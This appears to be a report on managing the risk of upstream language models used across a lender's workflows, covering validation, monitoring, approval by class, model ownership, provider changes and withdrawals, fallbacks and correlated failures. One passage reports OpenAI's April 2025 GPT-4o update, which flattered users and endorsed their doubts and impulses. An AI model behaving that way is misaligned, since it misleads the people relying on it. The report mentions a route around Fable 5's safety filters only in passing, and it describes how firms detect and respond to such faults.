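Under SR 26-2, validation has three parts: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. To assess conceptual soundness, validators examine how the developers designed a model, what they assumed and which data they chose. With the credit score, they can ask why the developers used loans from years of low unemployment and rebuild the score with loans from other years to see what changes.

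They can't do this with an upstream model, because the lender has neither the training data nor the weights (the numbers a model learns during training). *Responsible Innovation* (2025) gives this lack of visibility as one reason traditional model risk management struggles with language models. More access might not help much. In *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025) call it "virtually impossible" to test the integrity of such large training sets. They work at the US bank Wells Fargo but present the paper as their own views.

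The Federal Reserve recognizes that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but still considers it sound practice for a bank to understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance. It also accepts that comparing a model with others may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind it.

For a language model, validators can concentrate on what the firm designed. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend reviewing published research on the upstream model, the reasons for choosing it, the wording of the instructions, and the settings that control how random its output is. Validators should also check whether the firm's documents are short enough for the model to process at once. If a self-employed applicant's bank statements run to 300 pages and the software cuts off the last 100, the income figure could be wrong however capable the model is.

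The same paper recommends testing whether a simpler method would work well enough. For summaries, the simpler method might be a program that copies important sentences from a document instead of writing new ones. The lender could compare its income reader with an ordinary program that looks for salary payments in the standard statement layouts of the ten largest banks. If the ordinary program were nearly as accurate on those statements, the lender could use it for most applicants and keep the language model for unusual layouts.

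Vendors can supply some of the missing information in a model card, a structured document that sets out a model's assumptions, intended uses and limitations. The *Technology Operationalisation Guidelines* (2025) from ITFA, a trade-finance association, include an example card and an overview of requirements for AI vendors. A card is useful for ruling out uses that the vendor advises against, but it is the vendor's own account, written without knowledge of the lender's bank statements.

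This makes conceptual soundness the weakest of the three parts for an upstream model. Validators can show that the lender designed the use sensibly, but they can't establish why the model gives its answers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest tracing each fact in an output to its source, which can explain a single memo. They consider explaining the model's behaviour in general much harder and write that it needs considerable research.

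### Outcomes analysis when there is no single right answer

Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what happened in the world. When a use of a language model has a right answer, validators can test it almost as they would a traditional model. For the income reader, the lender could have two employees independently type in the income from 1,000 statements, then compare their entries with the tool's. If the tool got 12 wrong, its error rate would be 1.2%.

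The average can hide a serious weakness, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend grouping inputs by meaning or language to find segments where performance is unacceptable. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants are self-employed and nine of the 12 errors involve them. The tool then misreads 9% of self-employed applicants' incomes but only 0.3% of everyone else's. The lender might approve the tool for employees with regular salaries and have staff read the other statements by hand.

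A credit memo has no single right version, since two good underwriters would write different memos about the same applicant. Repayment doesn't settle whether a memo was good, because it becomes clear only months or years later and depends on much besides the memo. Validators can instead divide quality into parts and judge each separately. For summaries, Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose checking whether the text is complete, free of invented facts, and fluent. For tools that search documents before answering, they propose checking whether the search found the relevant passages, whether those passages support the answer, and whether the answer addresses the question.

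The lender could turn completeness into a checklist. Every memo would have to state the applicant's income, debts, missed payments and length of employment, and each figure would have to match the file. Whether the recommendation follows from these facts is still a matter of judgement, but validators can give the same memos to several underwriters and measure how often they agree. If underwriters agree only 80% of the time, the lender can't sensibly require the tool to agree with them 95% of the time.

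People can't read every memo, so firms also use automated checks, often with another language model as the judge. One method tests whether the source document contradicts the output. Another has the model answer the same question several times and treats differences between the answers as a sign that it made something up. This second method misses errors the model repeats, such as misreading a table the same way every time.

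Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore insist that people review a sample to measure how accurate the automated check is. Suppose the automated check flags 8% of 10,000 memos. Reviewers read 200 flagged memos and find errors in 60%, then read 200 unflagged memos and find errors in two, or 1%.

estimated error rate = 0.08 × 0.60 + 0.92 × 0.01 = 0.057, or about 5.7%

The flag rate alone would have given an estimate of 8%, and the confirmed flags alone 4.8%. The estimate is still rough because, with only two errors in 200 unflagged memos, the true rate in that group could be from about 0.1% to 3.6%, so the overall rate could be between about 5% and 8%.

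Validators also test robustness by changing an input in ways that shouldn't matter, such as replacing words with synonyms, adding spelling mistakes or changing the order of the documents. If the memo recommends a loan when the payslip comes before the bank statement but advises against it when the payslip comes after, the lender has found a fault without needing to know which recommendation was right. This makes robustness testing particularly useful for tasks with no single correct answer. Many language models generate text partly at random, so some variation will remain even when the input is identical, and validators should run each case several times.

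### Monitoring

For the credit score, monitoring mostly confirms that the original validation still holds. Monitoring has to cover more for an upstream model, because validators could establish less beforehand and the provider can change the model later. *Responsible Innovation* describes financial institutions as moving towards continuous monitoring and repeated validation after launch for this reason.

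Bhattacharyya and colleagues call for a plan that sets out what to measure, how often, what result counts as unacceptable, and what to do about it. For the tool that sorts complaints from other email, the lender's staff could check each month how many of 400 known complaints the tool catches. If it normally catches 95%, a result below 92% could trigger an investigation, since chance alone would rarely cause such a large drop. Below 88%, staff could go back to sorting by hand until someone fixed the problem.

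The paper also suggests monitoring whether people's requests stay within the range the validators tested. If employees start asking the office assistant about applicants' incomes as well as asking it to tidy notes, the lender may have found a new use. This monitoring requires keeping records of what employees type, which reduces privacy and trust.

Regular samples are poor at finding rare events. If a harmful output occurs once in 10,000 items, a monthly sample of 400 will find one about every two years. Morrison Foerster notes that monitoring may cover both average performance and infrequent events that could cause material harm. These infrequent events need specific alarms. For the missed-payments agent, the software could block and report any refund over $40, which would catch that error the first time it happened.

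### What banks have documented

Little public evidence shows how banks carry out these steps. Most of it comes from staff papers, trade bodies and consultancies, which tend to describe what a bank should do and rarely publish test results. Bhattacharyya and colleagues give one of the more detailed accounts, in which several independent groups assess a proposed use before developers test it. Validators then run their own tests and check that the tool behaves the same in everyday operation as it did in development.

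The risk rating depends on four things: how much the business relies on the output, how much harm errors could do, how complex the design is, and whether the bank can put the necessary controls in place. The last factor is unusual but sensible, because even a modest use may deserve a high rating if nobody can control it.

Their list of common controls includes locking a tool to one approved task and keeping its output out of automated workflows. The lender could lock its 12 in-house tools this way, but not an office assistant it bought so that employees could ask it for anything. The income reader would break the rule on automated workflows, because its figure goes straight into the credit score. The lender would have to add a human check, which the section on checking outputs examines, or justify an exception.

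In Singapore, 24 banks, insurers and other firms worked with the monetary authority on a handbook for managing AI risk in practice, published in March 2026. According to Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, the handbook covers ranking AI uses by materiality and controls over an AI system's working life, with case studies from the participating firms. These are useful examples, but firms that volunteer for case studies are probably better organized than most.

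### Approving the model, the use or a class of uses

IBM Promontory and McKinsey recommend governing AI by use, and ProSight prefers explicit approval for each use to blanket validation of a model. Approving the upstream model once for everyone takes the least work, since validators gather the evidence about it in one place and employees can start immediately. But that approval also covers tasks that nobody has tested.

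At the other extreme, *Generative AI in Financial Institution* (2025) recommends treating AI models as high-risk by default, with validation and approval before use and periodic validation afterwards. If a bank applied this to every use, it would catch more problems, but validators would spend as long on AI for meeting notes as on AI for loan decisions. They would also repeat many tests on the same upstream model. Employees who had to wait months for approval might use their personal AI accounts instead.

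A bank can also approve classes of use within set limits. One class might be "summarizing internal documents", provided that the tool handles no customer data, an employee reads each summary, no other system uses the output, and the volume stays below 5,000 items a month. Any use that meets these conditions can start as soon as its owner registers it. A use that fails any of them needs its own approval.

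To compare the work involved, we assume that validating the shared model takes 30 working days, validating one use or one class takes ten, and registering a use takes an hour. Of the 45 uses that depend on the model, eight rank high and the other 37 fit into four classes.

| Design | Validators' time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the model once | 30 days | Nobody tests the individual tasks |
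| Approve every use | 45 × 10 = 450 days | Slow, and repeats tests of the same model |
| Approve classes, and high-ranked uses individually | 30 + 80 + 40 + 5 = 155 days | Depends on owners registering uses honestly and staying within limits |

Approving every use would occupy two validators for about a year, not counting new uses or changes to old ones. Approving by class takes about a third of the time and still gives each high-ranked use its own test. IBM Promontory recommends a similar design, with a mandatory intake form for every use, independent validation only above a certain level of materiality, and a restricted environment where staff can experiment before a tool goes into operation.

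A manager could abuse the classes by registering a tool that processes 8,000 items a month as two tools that process 4,000 each. A class can also hide the total number of errors, because 37 uses may each stay within their limits while together making hundreds. The lender should limit the whole class as well as each use, for example by pausing new registrations when a pooled sample shows more than a set number of harmful errors a month. With that limit, approval by class is probably the best choice for a firm with dozens of uses, though a firm with only five could approve each one separately.

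### Who owns the shared model

Every use at the lender now has an owner, but the upstream model that 45 of them rely on may not. The head of underwriting is responsible for the memos, and the head of customer service for the complaint sorter. If both tools start to misread tables, each manager can report a fault in their own tool, but neither is responsible for calling the provider, warning the other 43 owners, or deciding whether everyone should stop using the model.

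The firm can't leave this to the provider. Singapore's final guidelines make financial institutions accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even when another company developed or runs it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The industry handbook, as quoted by Fintech News Singapore, takes the same position on AI that a firm buys. That makes the firm responsible, but it doesn't settle who inside the firm is accountable. American Banker's critique of SR 26-2 raises the question of who would be accountable if an agent's decisions put some groups of people at an unfair disadvantage. At the lender, it could be the agent's owner, whoever chose the upstream model, or whoever approved the combination.

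IBM Promontory recommends a central AI council of senior managers from model risk, compliance, security and the business areas. The council would approve standards and settle disputes over materiality, and a supporting team would run the intake system. A council can settle such disputes well, but it would be a poor owner for the shared model. If the model starts giving wrong answers, someone has to decide within minutes whether to switch it off, and a committee may not meet until the following week. IBM Promontory's guide also calls for clear authority to hold back deployments and return to an earlier version, which in practice means naming a person.

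The model's owner should probably work in technology or operations. The risk function has the broadest view, but if it owned the model, it would be validating its own work and could no longer offer effective challenge.

Giving this central owner a lot of authority has several advantages. One team can negotiate with the provider on behalf of all 45 uses, maintain a common set of tests, and notice when small problems in different departments have the same cause. Central staff also have less reason to rank a use low to avoid work. But they may not know what a dangerous omission in a credit memo looks like, or that underwriters have stopped reading the drafts. Local managers know these things or can easily find out. Sending every decision through the central team would also slow approvals down.

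The lender could divide authority by type of decision. The central owner would choose the upstream model and its permitted versions, run the shared tests, and be able to suspend the model for everyone. Each local owner would write the purpose, propose a rank, test the task, and be able to stop their own use without asking anyone. The risk function would check the proposed ranks and could raise them. All three would have to agree to start a high-ranked use, but any one of them could stop it.

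Disputes will remain because the uses have different needs. A new version of the model might write better memos but sort complaints less accurately, so the head of underwriting would want it immediately and the head of customer service would want to keep the old one. The central owner could run both versions as long as the provider offers the old one, but would have to test and pay for both.

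## Preparing for the provider to change or withdraw the model

Even if the lender keeps an old version of the shared model, the provider can change how that version behaves without changing its name. A government can also force the provider to withdraw the model. The lender therefore needs tests that reveal a change in behaviour, and a plan for doing the work without the model.

### Which changes a firm can refuse

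When the lender's software calls an upstream model, it specifies either a fixed version or whichever version is newest. Specifying a fixed version, which engineers call pinning, keeps a tool on the same weights when the provider releases a new model. Without pinning, the tool switches to the new model on release day, before anyone at the lender has tested it.

Pinning fixes the weights, but a model's answers also depend on the software around it.

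| What changes | Example | Can a firm refuse it by pinning? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A new version replaces the June one | Yes, until the provider retires the old version |
| Default settings | The model spends less effort on each request | No, but the firm can often choose the setting itself |
| System prompt (standing instructions that precede each request) | A limit on the length of answers | No, in a finished product. A firm that calls the model directly writes its own |
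| Safety filter | A stricter check on questions about biology | No |
| Routing and hardware | Some requests go to the wrong servers | No |
| Retirement or withdrawal | The provider switches the version off | No |

A safety filter is a smaller AI system that blocks requests or answers that look dangerous. On Fable 5, a model in Anthropic's Claude family, the filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A customer's document could therefore cause a block even if the employee's request was harmless. In Anthropic's apps, another Claude model then answers by default and the user sees a notice. A firm that calls Fable 5 from its own software has to set up a substitute model itself.

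These filters can matter a great deal in some fields. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that in one test, the model's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% when refusals counted as failures.

A provider can also weaken some answers without notifying users. Anthropic deliberately limited the help that Fable 5, released in June 2026, gave with building advanced AI, and users could not tell when this happened. Anthropic had disclosed the limit in a 319-page document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After protests, the company said it would make the limit visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Few lenders would have noticed this limit, but a provider could apply the same technique to other requests.

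### When a vendor chooses the version

The lender can't pin the models behind the 18 AI features in its vendors' software. Each vendor chooses the version, writes the instructions, and decides what happens when a request fails.

A model's behaviour can also depend on which cloud company hosts it. In August 2025, a fault began sending some requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. It affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, but at most 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% on Google's, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). Filter updates can also arrive at different times. Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology filter on its own services on 6 August 2026, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow. Two of the lender's vendors could therefore name the same model while their products behave differently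 for a while.

The lender can ask for contract terms that require each vendor to name the model, version and host, give notice before changing them, and keep the old version available for a set period. If a vendor refuses, the lender can still run a few documents with known answers through the product each week and check whether the results change.

### Faults that providers have documented

OpenAI and Anthropic have published unusually detailed accounts of their own faults. Other providers may have had similar problems without describing them.

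| Event | Duration | Share of traffic | How it came to light | What customers could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About five days | Not given, but the release was complete by the second day | User feedback and internal signals | A change in tone that OpenAI had not announced |
| Three faults in Claude, August–September 2025 | Up to a month each | For one fault, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour | User reports helped find the causes | Occasional bad answers under the same model name |
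| Three changes to Claude Code, March–April 2026 | 47 days from the first change to the last fix | Not given | User reports | A notice about one change, but no sign of the caching bug |

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. A later section examines this alignment fault. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

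OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before release, the company's standard tests of the update generally looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It did not announce the change because it expected the effect to be subtle. A customer that tested only accuracy could easily have missed the problem too.

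The 2025 faults in Claude came from the infrastructure that runs the models. Besides the routing error, a faulty server setting corrupted some output, and a bug in the software that prepares models for Google's chips affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The symptoms differed between models and platforms, so the reports did not point to one cause. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the routing fault from 5 August to 4 September. Anthropic posted those dates on 9 September, after fixing the fault.

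Pinning would not have prevented any of this, and the lender would have had trouble detecting it through its own monitoring. In a monthly check of 400 known complaints, a fault that misroutes 0.8% of requests would affect about three, and some of those might still get the right answer.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the 2026 case, which involved the company's tool for programmers. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the model's default effort to make it respond faster, and told users why in the product. On 26 March, a bug began deleting the model's record of its earlier reasoning throughout a session, instead of only once after an idle hour. On 16 April, Anthropic added a system-prompt instruction to keep most final answers under 100 words. It had found no problem in several weeks of testing, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop in quality on one measure.

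None of the changes affected customers who called the models directly, so a firm's exposure depended on which product it had bought. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, examined 6,852 of her session files and found that the model had begun doing less research before editing code. A firm that deletes its AI logs after a week could not make this comparison.

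Outages are easier to notice. On 14 December 2025, a network error made several Claude models partly unavailable for 78 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025). On 23 June 2026, errors affected multiple models and all the main Claude products. Anthropic identified the problem within six minutes, but its early updates omitted how widespread the errors were, as The Next Web's *Claude's latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) points out. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* puts the availability of Anthropic's service for software developers at 98.95% in spring 2026, compared with a norm of 99.99% for cloud services. Over a 30-day month, that is about seven and a half hours of downtime instead of four minutes.

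### The cost of retesting

Suppose a use makes harmful errors in 1% of its outputs, and the lender wants to know whether a new version has doubled the rate to 2%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of outputs to check from each version is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If the lender has kept its results for the old version, it needs to check only the new one. For 45 uses, it would have to check about 104,000 outputs per update. At two minutes each, two people would need about ten months. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 in April, so the lender would still be testing one version when the next arrived.

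If a long record of checks has shown the lender that the old version's rate is almost exactly 1%, it needs to check only about 980 outputs from the new version, or 44,000 across the 45 uses. That is still too many to check after every update. The Federal Reserve accepts that the timing and nature of validation can depend on how often and how much a model changes. This principle is just as useful for generative AI.

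The lender could pool 51 outputs from each use, about 2,300 in all, to detect a doubling of the average error rate. A pooled test can miss a problem confined to one use. If one use's error rate jumped from 1% to 10%, the test would have only about a 10% chance of detecting it. The lender can largely fix this by also investigating any use with three or more errors among its 51 outputs. That rule would catch such a jump about 90% of the time, but it would also raise roughly two false alarms in every three updates.

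The lender could run both versions of its income reader on the same 2,300 bank statements and have people check only those where the figures differ. If the versions disagreed on 4% of statements, people would check 92. This doesn't find errors that both versions make, but the new version didn't introduce those. The method works less well for credit memos, because two sound drafts will almost always differ in wording.

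**Sentinel cases** are inputs with known answers that a program sends to the model every day, even when the provider has announced no change. They might include long documents, tables and statements from self-employed applicants. If a fault spoils 5% of such documents, a set of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one failure. Sentinel cases reveal only problems that someone thought to test for, so the lender should add a case whenever a new kind of error reaches a customer.

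**Staged release.** A firm can also send a small share of its work to a new version before moving the rest. If a use handles 2,000 items a month, a 5% share is 100 items. At an error rate of 2%, the new version would cause about two harmful errors a month instead of 40. Staging limits the damage but provides little evidence about the error rate, because the lender would need 23 months to collect 2,300 outputs at that share.

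The lender could combine these designs by fully testing the eight high-ranked uses that depend on the shared model and pooling the other 37. This would require about 21,000 outputs, a fifth of the original number. Comparing versions on the same inputs would further reduce the work for uses that produce figures or categories. Staged release requires a pinned version to fall back on, so the lender would rely mostly on its sentinel cases for changes to filters and servers.

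### The Pentagon's order to remove Claude

A customer may have to stop using a model even when it works well. In early 2026, Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, ordered a ban on commercial activity between it and military contractors, and gave it six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). A Pentagon memo of 6 March gave military commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks, according to CBS News' *Internal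 Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

The first order's six-month deadline would have fallen on 27 August, but the March memo extended it to 2 September. A second memo, dated 2 April, restarted the 180-day period and moved the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The two memos were almost identical, but the second no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk.

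The law firm Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* predicted that the Pentagon would make contractors certify that they did not use Claude in their workflows. A contractor could not safely certify this just by checking whether it had a contract with Anthropic, because its staff might have been using Claude through another product, such as Microsoft's Copilot, without the purchasing department knowing.

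Neither the Pentagon nor its contractors appear to have published a count of the uses they found, so the public evidence of their dependence is indirect. Officials allowed exemptions for mission-critical work with no viable alternative, which suggests they expected to find such work. The later deadlines may mean removal was harder than Hegseth first assumed, although legal or administrative reasons could also explain them.

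A D.C. Circuit panel upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The majority found ample support for the department's conclusion that continued use of Claude by the department or its contractors posed a national-security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicted with a California federal court's decision on a parallel designation (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court does not appear to have decided by early December, so the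 exclusion stands.

### A withdrawal without notice

Customers had no such transition period in June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. The government was concerned about a way around the safety filters, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it cut off both models for every customer. Its other models remained available.

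The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days later according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Access returned the next day on Anthropic's services and later on other companies' clouds. Fable 5 had been public for three days before the withdrawal, so firms that used pinned, tested versions of older models had little reason to depend on it yet. Firms whose software automatically adopted the newest model were more exposed.

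Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised customers to look for every direct and indirect connection to the two models, including by checking model names and aliases, the rules that route requests, and whether a vendor might keep sending requests to a suspended model. The law firm also warned that switching to another Claude model could require customers to review data restrictions, validation and promises to their own customers again. An inventory that already listed the model and vendor chain for each use would make that review much faster at the lender.

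Fable 5 also behaved differently after it returned. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a new filter blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often, and those requests went to the less capable Opus 4.8. Some users reported worse performance within days, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. A firm that had switched to a fallback would therefore have needed to retest Fable 5 before switching back.

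### Choosing a fallback

The Pentagon's order and the June withdrawal required different fallbacks. An older Claude model would have kept a tool running in June, but it would not have helped a military contractor that had to remove all of Anthropic's products.

| Fallback | When it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Another model from the same provider | One model is withdrawn or gets worse | Fails if the whole provider is down or barred |
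| A second provider | The first provider is unavailable | Needs its own contract, instructions and validation |
| A smaller model on the firm's own computers | Any outside provider is unavailable | Often less capable, and the firm must run it |
| Manual work | All AI is unavailable or untrustworthy | Limited staff, who may lose practice |

The lender can't assume that its instructions will work equally well on a second provider's model. Anthropic says that its own models each behave slightly differently and that it spends time adapting Claude Code before each release. The lender would have to do similar work for every use it planned to move, then repeat it as both models changed. That is probably worth doing for the eight high-ranked uses but not for tidying meeting notes.

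A lender that runs a model locally holds the weights, so the provider can't change or withdraw the model, and the lender could use the same version for years. According to Axios, Chinese companies release such models that rival Opus 4.8 in capability. But US examiners have been asking banks whether they use technology developed in China, so a lender that chose a Chinese model should expect questions.

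A plan to fall back on manual work needs an estimate of how much staff can handle. If the lender receives 300 applications a day and staff can process only 40 by hand, the backlog would reach 3,120 after 12 working days, roughly the length of the Fable 5 withdrawal. Combining modest fallbacks can work better than one expensive replacement. If an ordinary program could read the 80% of statements with standard layouts, staff would have 60 applications a day to read, and the backlog after 12 days would be only 240.

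### Why fallbacks need practice

A fallback can fail at the moment of switching. According to Anthropic's help page, when a filter blocks a Fable 5 request from a firm's own software and the firm has not configured a substitute, the software receives the code for a successful response, with a separate field giving the reason the model stopped. If the lender's engineers had programmed the fallback to start only after an error code, it would not start, and an empty answer might pass to the next step.

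A fallback can also fail for more ordinary reasons. The access key for the second provider may have expired. Someone may have improved the main tool's instructions without updating the fallback's, or the only two employees who knew how to read complicated statements may have left. With a written plan, all of these problems can go unnoticed for years.

The lender could start with a drill in a test system, then switch off the income reader for an hour on a quiet day. It should record how long staff take to notice, how long the fallback takes to start, and how many applications and errors the fallback produces. It should also practise switching back to the income reader, since staff need to know which applications they have already processed by hand.

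Drills that test one use at a time can miss a staff shortage. The manual fallback plans for ten uses may all rely on the same five employees, and each drill would succeed because the other nine uses were still running. The lender therefore also needs an exercise in which all 45 uses of the shared model stop together. Managers can do most of this exercise on paper by comparing the total staff hours required by the fallback plans with the hours available.

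Drills should also cover a model that keeps running but gives wrong answers, since someone must then decide to use the fallback. The lender could practise with altered sentinel results to see whether the central owner suspends the model at the agreed threshold or waits for the provider to confirm a fault.

### EU and UK rules on critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to have exit strategies for technology services that support critical or important functions. Firms must document these strategies, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. Their contracts must also require the supplier to keep providing such services for a transition period while the firm moves elsewhere. These rules could well cover a model that helps decide on loans, but probably not one that tidies meeting notes.

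DORA also gives EU authorities direct oversight of suppliers they designate as critical. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models. A bank might therefore use a model through a cloud host that is under direct oversight, even though the model's developer is not.

In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the financial system. Under rules in force since January 2025, designated suppliers must report serious incidents and test how they would cope with severe disruption. Banks remain responsible for their own plans. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects them to prepare for both an orderly exit from a supplier arrangement and a "stressed exit", such as after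 a supplier fails.

The Pentagon's 180 days allowed an orderly exit, whereas the June withdrawal was a stressed exit. DORA's contractual transition period would have been little help to an EU bank in June, because a contract can't make a US provider keep serving foreign customers after the US government has ordered it to stop.

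## Measuring how many workflows could fail together

The lender's fallback plans depend on how many uses could fail at once. US supervisors consider it sound practice to assess model risk in aggregate, but the lender can't calculate the chance of a joint failure from 45 separate failure rates alone, because that chance also depends on whether the uses tend to fail in the same months.

### Three kinds of joint failure

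In a shared outage, the provider's service stops, and so does every use of the model. The lender can count the affected uses using its dependency graph, and staff notice the problem quickly.

A shared error on the same input is harder to notice. Suppose an applicant's bank statement shows a $4,500 transfer from savings to a current account, and the model mistakes it for salary. The income reader, the memo tool and a fraud check all read that statement, so all three could make the same mistake. If they did, an underwriter who compared their outputs would find that they agreed. To measure this risk, the lender has to give several tools the same documents and compare their errors.

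A shared weakness can also stay hidden until rare conditions expose it. Suppose the model often confuses day and month in documents that mix US and European dates. The lender almost never receives such documents until it buys a portfolio of loans from a foreign bank. The income reader, the complaint sorter and the contract tool then all start making mistakes in the same month, although no two of them read the same document. Ordinary monitoring would have found nothing wrong beforehand, so the lender would have had to test the three workflows on documents with mixed dates to find the weakness.

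### How a rare fault changes the odds

Suppose each of the 45 uses fails in 2% of months, meaning that it produces enough bad output for its owner to stop it. On average, 0.9 uses fail per month. If they fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail in the same month is:

sum over k from 10 to 45 of C(45, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(45 − k) ≈ 1 in 58 million

Here C(45, k) is the number of ways to choose k uses out of 45. On this estimate, the lender would have no reason to plan for ten failures at once.

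Now suppose that the shared model develops a fault in 0.5% of months, or about once every 17 years, and that in such a month each use fails with 60% probability. Statisticians call this a common-shock model. To keep each use's average at 2%, the failure rate in ordinary months has to be slightly lower:

(0.02 − 0.005 × 0.60) / 0.995 ≈ 1.7%

In a month when the shared fault occurs, 27 uses fail on average, and at least ten almost certainly do. The chance of ten or more failures in any given month is therefore about 0.5%, roughly 290,000 times higher than before, although no single use has become less reliable.

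The correlation between any two uses is still small. Correlation is 0 when failures are independent and 1 when two uses always fail together. Here it is:

0.005 × 0.995 × (0.60 − 0.017)² / (0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 0.09

Changing the assumptions shows how little one can learn about large failures from the 0.09 figure, which a manager might reasonably ignore in a report. In every row, each use still fails in 2% of months on average.

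| Shared fault | Correlation between two uses | Ten or more fail | Twenty or more fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 month in 58 million | Practically never |
| In 0.5% of months, stops each use with 60% probability | 0.09 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| In 0.5% of months, stops each use with 20% probability | 0.008 | 1 in 485 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| In 5% of months, stops each use with 20% probability | 0.09 | 1 in 49 | 1 in 110,000 |

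The second and fourth rows have the same correlation, but twenty failures at once are over 500 times more likely in the second. To plan for large failures, the lender needs to estimate separately how often a shared fault occurs and how many uses it stops, because an average correlation combines the two.

The lender's records won't help much with the first estimate, because there is an 83% chance that three years of records contain no shared fault. In that case, they would show 45 uses that fail separately in about 1.7% of months. To be 95% confident that shared faults occur in fewer than 0.5% of months, the lender would need about 50 years of records without a shared fault, far longer than it will keep any model. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about safety-critical software at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.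 They argue that when failures have to be extremely rare, experiments can't justify assuming that separate programs fail independently.

The lender can estimate how many uses a fault would stop more easily than how often faults will happen. In a test system, engineers could corrupt the shared model's answers in the same way for all 45 uses, then count how many uses pass on bad output. A tool that checks its figures against another record might catch the error, while one that copies them straight into a loan file would not. To estimate the frequency, the lender has to rely on judgement and on the faults that providers have disclosed.

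### Independent programmers who made the same mistakes

The lender might expect products from different companies to fail independently. Engineers once hoped for something similar from N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same task and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the main trial of one million tests.

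The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of tests. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 tests if their failures had been independent. They actually did so on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

Programmers at both universities had made the same subtle mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson concluded that redundancy may be less reliable than the theory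 of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. They warned that the result might not extend to other applications.

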